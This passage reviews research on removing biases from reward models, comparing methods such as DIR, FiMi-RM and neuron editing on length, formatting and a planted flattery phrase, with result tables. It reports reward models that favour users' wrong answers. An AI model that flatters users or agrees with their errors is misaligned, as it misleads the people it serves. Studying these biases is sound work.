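| None (starting model) | 62.8 | 66.6 | 754 |
| Skywork | 63.3 | 65.1 | 692 |
| PoE | 63.1 | 65.0 | 676 |
| ALBM | 63.9 | 65.4 | 722 |
| InfoRM | 62.8 | 66.8 | 691 |
| DIR | 66.2 | 67.5 | 679 |

Skywork is a popular public reward model. PoE uses a separate output to capture the effect of length, ALBM adapts its length correction to the prompt, and InfoRM compresses the embedding without specifying any attribute.

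DIR's average is 3.4 points above the starting model's, but TriviaQA alone accounts for 2.6 of these points. Accuracy on that test rose from 32.6% to 55.9% with DIR, 49.0% with Skywork and 52.1% with ALBM. Reinforcement learning on general prompts is unlikely to teach a model so many facts, so the jump probably comes from a change in how it words its answers. On the other eight tests, DIR averaged 0.9 points above the starting model and 0.7 above InfoRM. The results don't include the variation between runs, so a lead this small could be due to chance.

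The evidence is somewhat better for a second starting model, which had no earlier preference training. Its average rose from 55.7% to 59.3% with DIR, compared with 57.9% for the best competing method, and the gain depended less on a single test.

Answers became 10% shorter with DIR, but they also became 8% shorter with Skywork, so most of the reduction did not require the penalty. A large Qwen language model, used to judge quality, preferred the answers produced with DIR to the starting model's 54.3% of the time, compared with 51.0% to 51.9% for the other reward models.

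Li and colleagues also added the penalty to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The trained model's win rate against the starting model rose from 44.1% without the penalty to 49.1% with it, so it still did not beat the starting model.

### Flattery as a fixed phrase

To imitate flattery, Li and colleagues put "Yes, you are right." before some of the training responses. They varied the share of the data they altered (20%, 40% or 80%) and how often they added the phrase to the chosen response rather than the rejected one (30%, 50% or 70%). They tested each reward model on clean pairs and on pairs with the phrase added to the rejected response.

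The phrase favours the chosen response only in the 70% settings. The table gives accuracy in these settings, in per cent, on clean pairs and then on pairs with the phrase:

| Share of data altered | Ordinary training | InfoRM | DIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 85.2 / 83.1 | 86.0 / 86.6 | 87.5 / 85.1 |
| 40% | 84.4 / 82.6 | 86.3 / 87.2 | 87.4 / 88.6 |
| 80% | 86.4 / 79.7 | 86.4 / 84.0 | 87.2 / 86.2 |

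DIR helped most when 80% of the data contained the phrase. In that setting, adding the phrase to rejected responses lowered accuracy by 1.0 point after training with DIR, compared with 6.7 points after ordinary training. Accuracy was compared on clean pairs, altered pairs and both together in each of the nine settings. DIR came first in 21 of these 27 comparisons, and four of the six exceptions were on clean pairs.

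In the 30% settings, the phrase is a sign of a rejected response. A reward model that ignored the phrase would be equally accurate whether or not the rejected response contained it, but the DIR model was 3.8 to 6.5 points more accurate when it did. The DIR model was therefore still using the phrase, even though its accuracy was high.

Penalising length and flattery together, with a separate bias predictor for each, worked slightly less well on each bias than penalising that bias alone. With 80% of the data altered, accuracy on pairs with the phrase was 85.1% with both penalties and 86.2% with the flattery penalty alone. The correlation with length was 0.42 with both penalties, 0.41 with the length penalty alone and 0.47 after ordinary training.

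Real flattery is harder to isolate than a fixed phrase. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five public reward models on questions that each model could answer correctly on its own. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models favoured that answer 24% to 63% of the time. Fein and colleagues tried removing the direction in the hidden state that corresponded to agreement, but could not reduce agreement with wrong users without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other harm. Agreement and correctness seem to share evidence, as age and gender do in faces. DIR's test with a fixed phrase does not show whether a non-linear penalty would separate them.

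### Bold text and lists

To test formatting bias, Li and colleagues started from 71,600 preference pairs and added pairs that wrongly favoured formatting. The chosen response was a bold version of the rejected one in 0.7% of the training pairs, and a version with a list in another 1.4%. This was enough to create a strong bias. The first two columns below show how often the reward model preferred the formatted version, where 50% is neutral. The last column shows the average over four parts of RewardBench.

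| Training method | Bold (%) | List (%) | RewardBench accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.0 | 92.5 | 84.5 |
| Ordinary, without the biased pairs | 49.0 | 52.5 | 78.4 |
| Format decoupling, an earlier method | 50.5 | 53.0 | 85.7 |
| DIR | 51.2 | 52.0 | 88.7 |

DIR and deleting the biased pairs both removed almost all of the preference for formatting, so DIR's advantage is in general accuracy. Li and colleagues take the 6-point loss after deletion as evidence that discarding data harms the reward model. That loss is surprisingly large if only about 2% of the pairs were removed, and some of it may be chance because there were no repeated runs.

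This is the most favourable case for a penalty because the two responses have the same content, so their formatting provides no information about quality. Length is usually more closely tied to content.

### Straight lines and fitted curves

The simplest correction for length subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for every word or token. ODIN, an earlier method, gives the reward model one output for length and another for quality, and uses linear correlation to separate them. Both methods assume that the effect of length is linear.

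Zhao and colleagues found that the reward in their models rose almost linearly with length only for short responses, then levelled off and sometimes fell slightly. Suppose that length adds 0.01 points per token up to 200 tokens and nothing after that. Subtracting 0.01 points per token cancels the effect for short responses but takes 6 points too many from an 800-token response, so the corrected reward would favour shorter responses.

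Their method, FiMi-RM, first trains an ordinary reward model so that the bias can develop. A small network then takes only the response length and learns to output a value that correlates as strongly as possible with the reward. The reward model trains on the preference loss plus the size of this correlation, and the two networks alternate every eight steps. This is again a form of adversarial training. With an ideal length network, the penalty is zero exactly when the average reward is the same at every length, so it covers nonlinear relationships between length and average reward but not differences in the spread of rewards at each length.

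FiMi-RM raised accuracy on pairs where the rejected response was longer, lowered it where the chosen response was longer, and slightly reduced it overall. Zhao and colleagues argue that the lower accuracy does not mean the model is worse at assessing responses. A reward model that always preferred the longer response would score 58% overall, despite getting every pair with a longer rejected response wrong. Language models trained on FiMi-RM's preferences gave shorter answers and had higher win rates when the comparison controlled for length.

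### Editing a finished reward model

Fein and colleagues correct reward models without retraining them. They take the average hidden state of long correct answers, subtract that of short correct answers, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction p. They then remove it from every hidden state h:

h′ = h − (p·h) p

On the examples that determined p, the long and short answers now have the same average hidden state. If the reward is a linear function of the hidden state, they also have the same average reward. The hidden state can still encode length non-linearly, so the edit does not guarantee zero mutual information.

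It nevertheless worked on new prompts. Across the five reward models, the average size of the correlation between reward and length among answers to the same prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04 on general requests. On school mathematics problems it fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and the highest-scoring of 64 answers was correct 62.8% of the time, up from 62.1%. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 dropped from 70.1% to 69.3%. For general requests, the direction had to be computed from similar prompts, because the best direction depends on the data.

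Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, edit individual neurons instead. They use 500 examples to find the neurons whose activity correlates most strongly with length, paragraph breaks, words repeated from the prompt, exclamation marks or bold text. When the reward model scores a new response, they set each of these neurons, fewer than 2% of the total, to its median activity.

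The table compares this with two other corrections of the same reward model, FsfairX. Locally weighted regression estimates how reward varies around each length and subtracts the result. The first two columns give percentage accuracy on RewardBench, and the last two give it on RM-Bench.

| Correction | Better response longer | Better response shorter | Easy pairs | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
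| None | 95.1 | 77.9 | 88.4 | 49.8 |
| Fixed length penalty | 93.5 | 85.1 | 82.4 | 59.6 |
| Locally weighted regression | 93.5 | 86.0 | 59.6 | 80.1 |
| Neuron editing | 95.3 | 78.0 | 89.0 | 49.0 |

Shinoda and colleagues emphasise that neuron editing avoids the trade-off between accuracy on easy pairs and accuracy on hard ones. For this reward model, it does so mostly because it changes so little. The gap on RewardBench is still 17 points with neuron editing, while the length penalty halves the gap. Regression overcorrects on RM-Bench, making the reward model more accurate on hard pairs than on easy ones.

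They also trained Llama 3 8B on preferences from each corrected version. The length penalty raised the model's length-controlled win rate on the AlpacaEval benchmark from 37.8% to 44.0%, but lowered its raw win rate from 49.7% to 46.9%. Neuron editing raised the length-controlled rate to 39.5% and the raw rate to 51.2%. Which correction looks better depends on how far the language model judging the answers was right to prefer longer ones.

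### When length is a sign of quality

A reward model that ignores length completely could undervalue a long answer that is better because it explains more. Some corrections for length have already gone too far. Fein and colleagues gave reward models three answers to each of several school mathematics problems: a correct one of about 171 words, a wrong one of about 184, and a wordier version of the correct one, at about 477. An older reward model chose correctly far more often when the correct answer was wordy. Several newer ones, trained on data curated to remove the preference for length, chose correctly more often when the correct answer was concise, and sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a wordy correct one.

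They reply that the reward should not depend on length among equally correct answers, rather than among all answers. This is a conditional criterion, like I(Z;B|Y), with correctness as the label. Longer answers can still receive higher rewards on average if they are more often right.

Meeting this criterion can increase the overall correlation with length. Fein and colleagues' edit reduced that correlation from 0.611 to 0.067 for the older reward model, but raised it from 0.267 to 0.305 for one of the newer models, which had penalised wordiness. A developer who judged the edit by the overall correlation alone would have rejected it for the newer model.

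DIR's conditional penalty uses the human choice as the label, and that choice may be biased. Suppose the better response is longer in half of the pairs and shorter in the other half. Suppose also that people always choose the better response when it is longer, but choose the worse one 20% of the time when the better one is shorter. The chosen response is then longer in 60% of pairs, close to the 58% in Zhao and colleagues' data. A perfect judge of quality would agree with people on every pair where they chose the shorter response, but on only 83% of the pairs where they chose the longer one.

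Requiring equal accuracy on the two kinds of pair would therefore penalise the perfect judge and leave some preference for length in place. The penalty would be small, at 0.08 bits if the embedding records only which response is better, compared with 0.97 bits if it records only which is longer. DIR would still push the reward model in roughly the right direction, but complete independence would be the wrong target. Labels without the raters' bias avoid this problem. Such labels are available in mathematics, where anyone can check the answer, but for open-ended requests the trade-off between length and correctness is much harder to measure.
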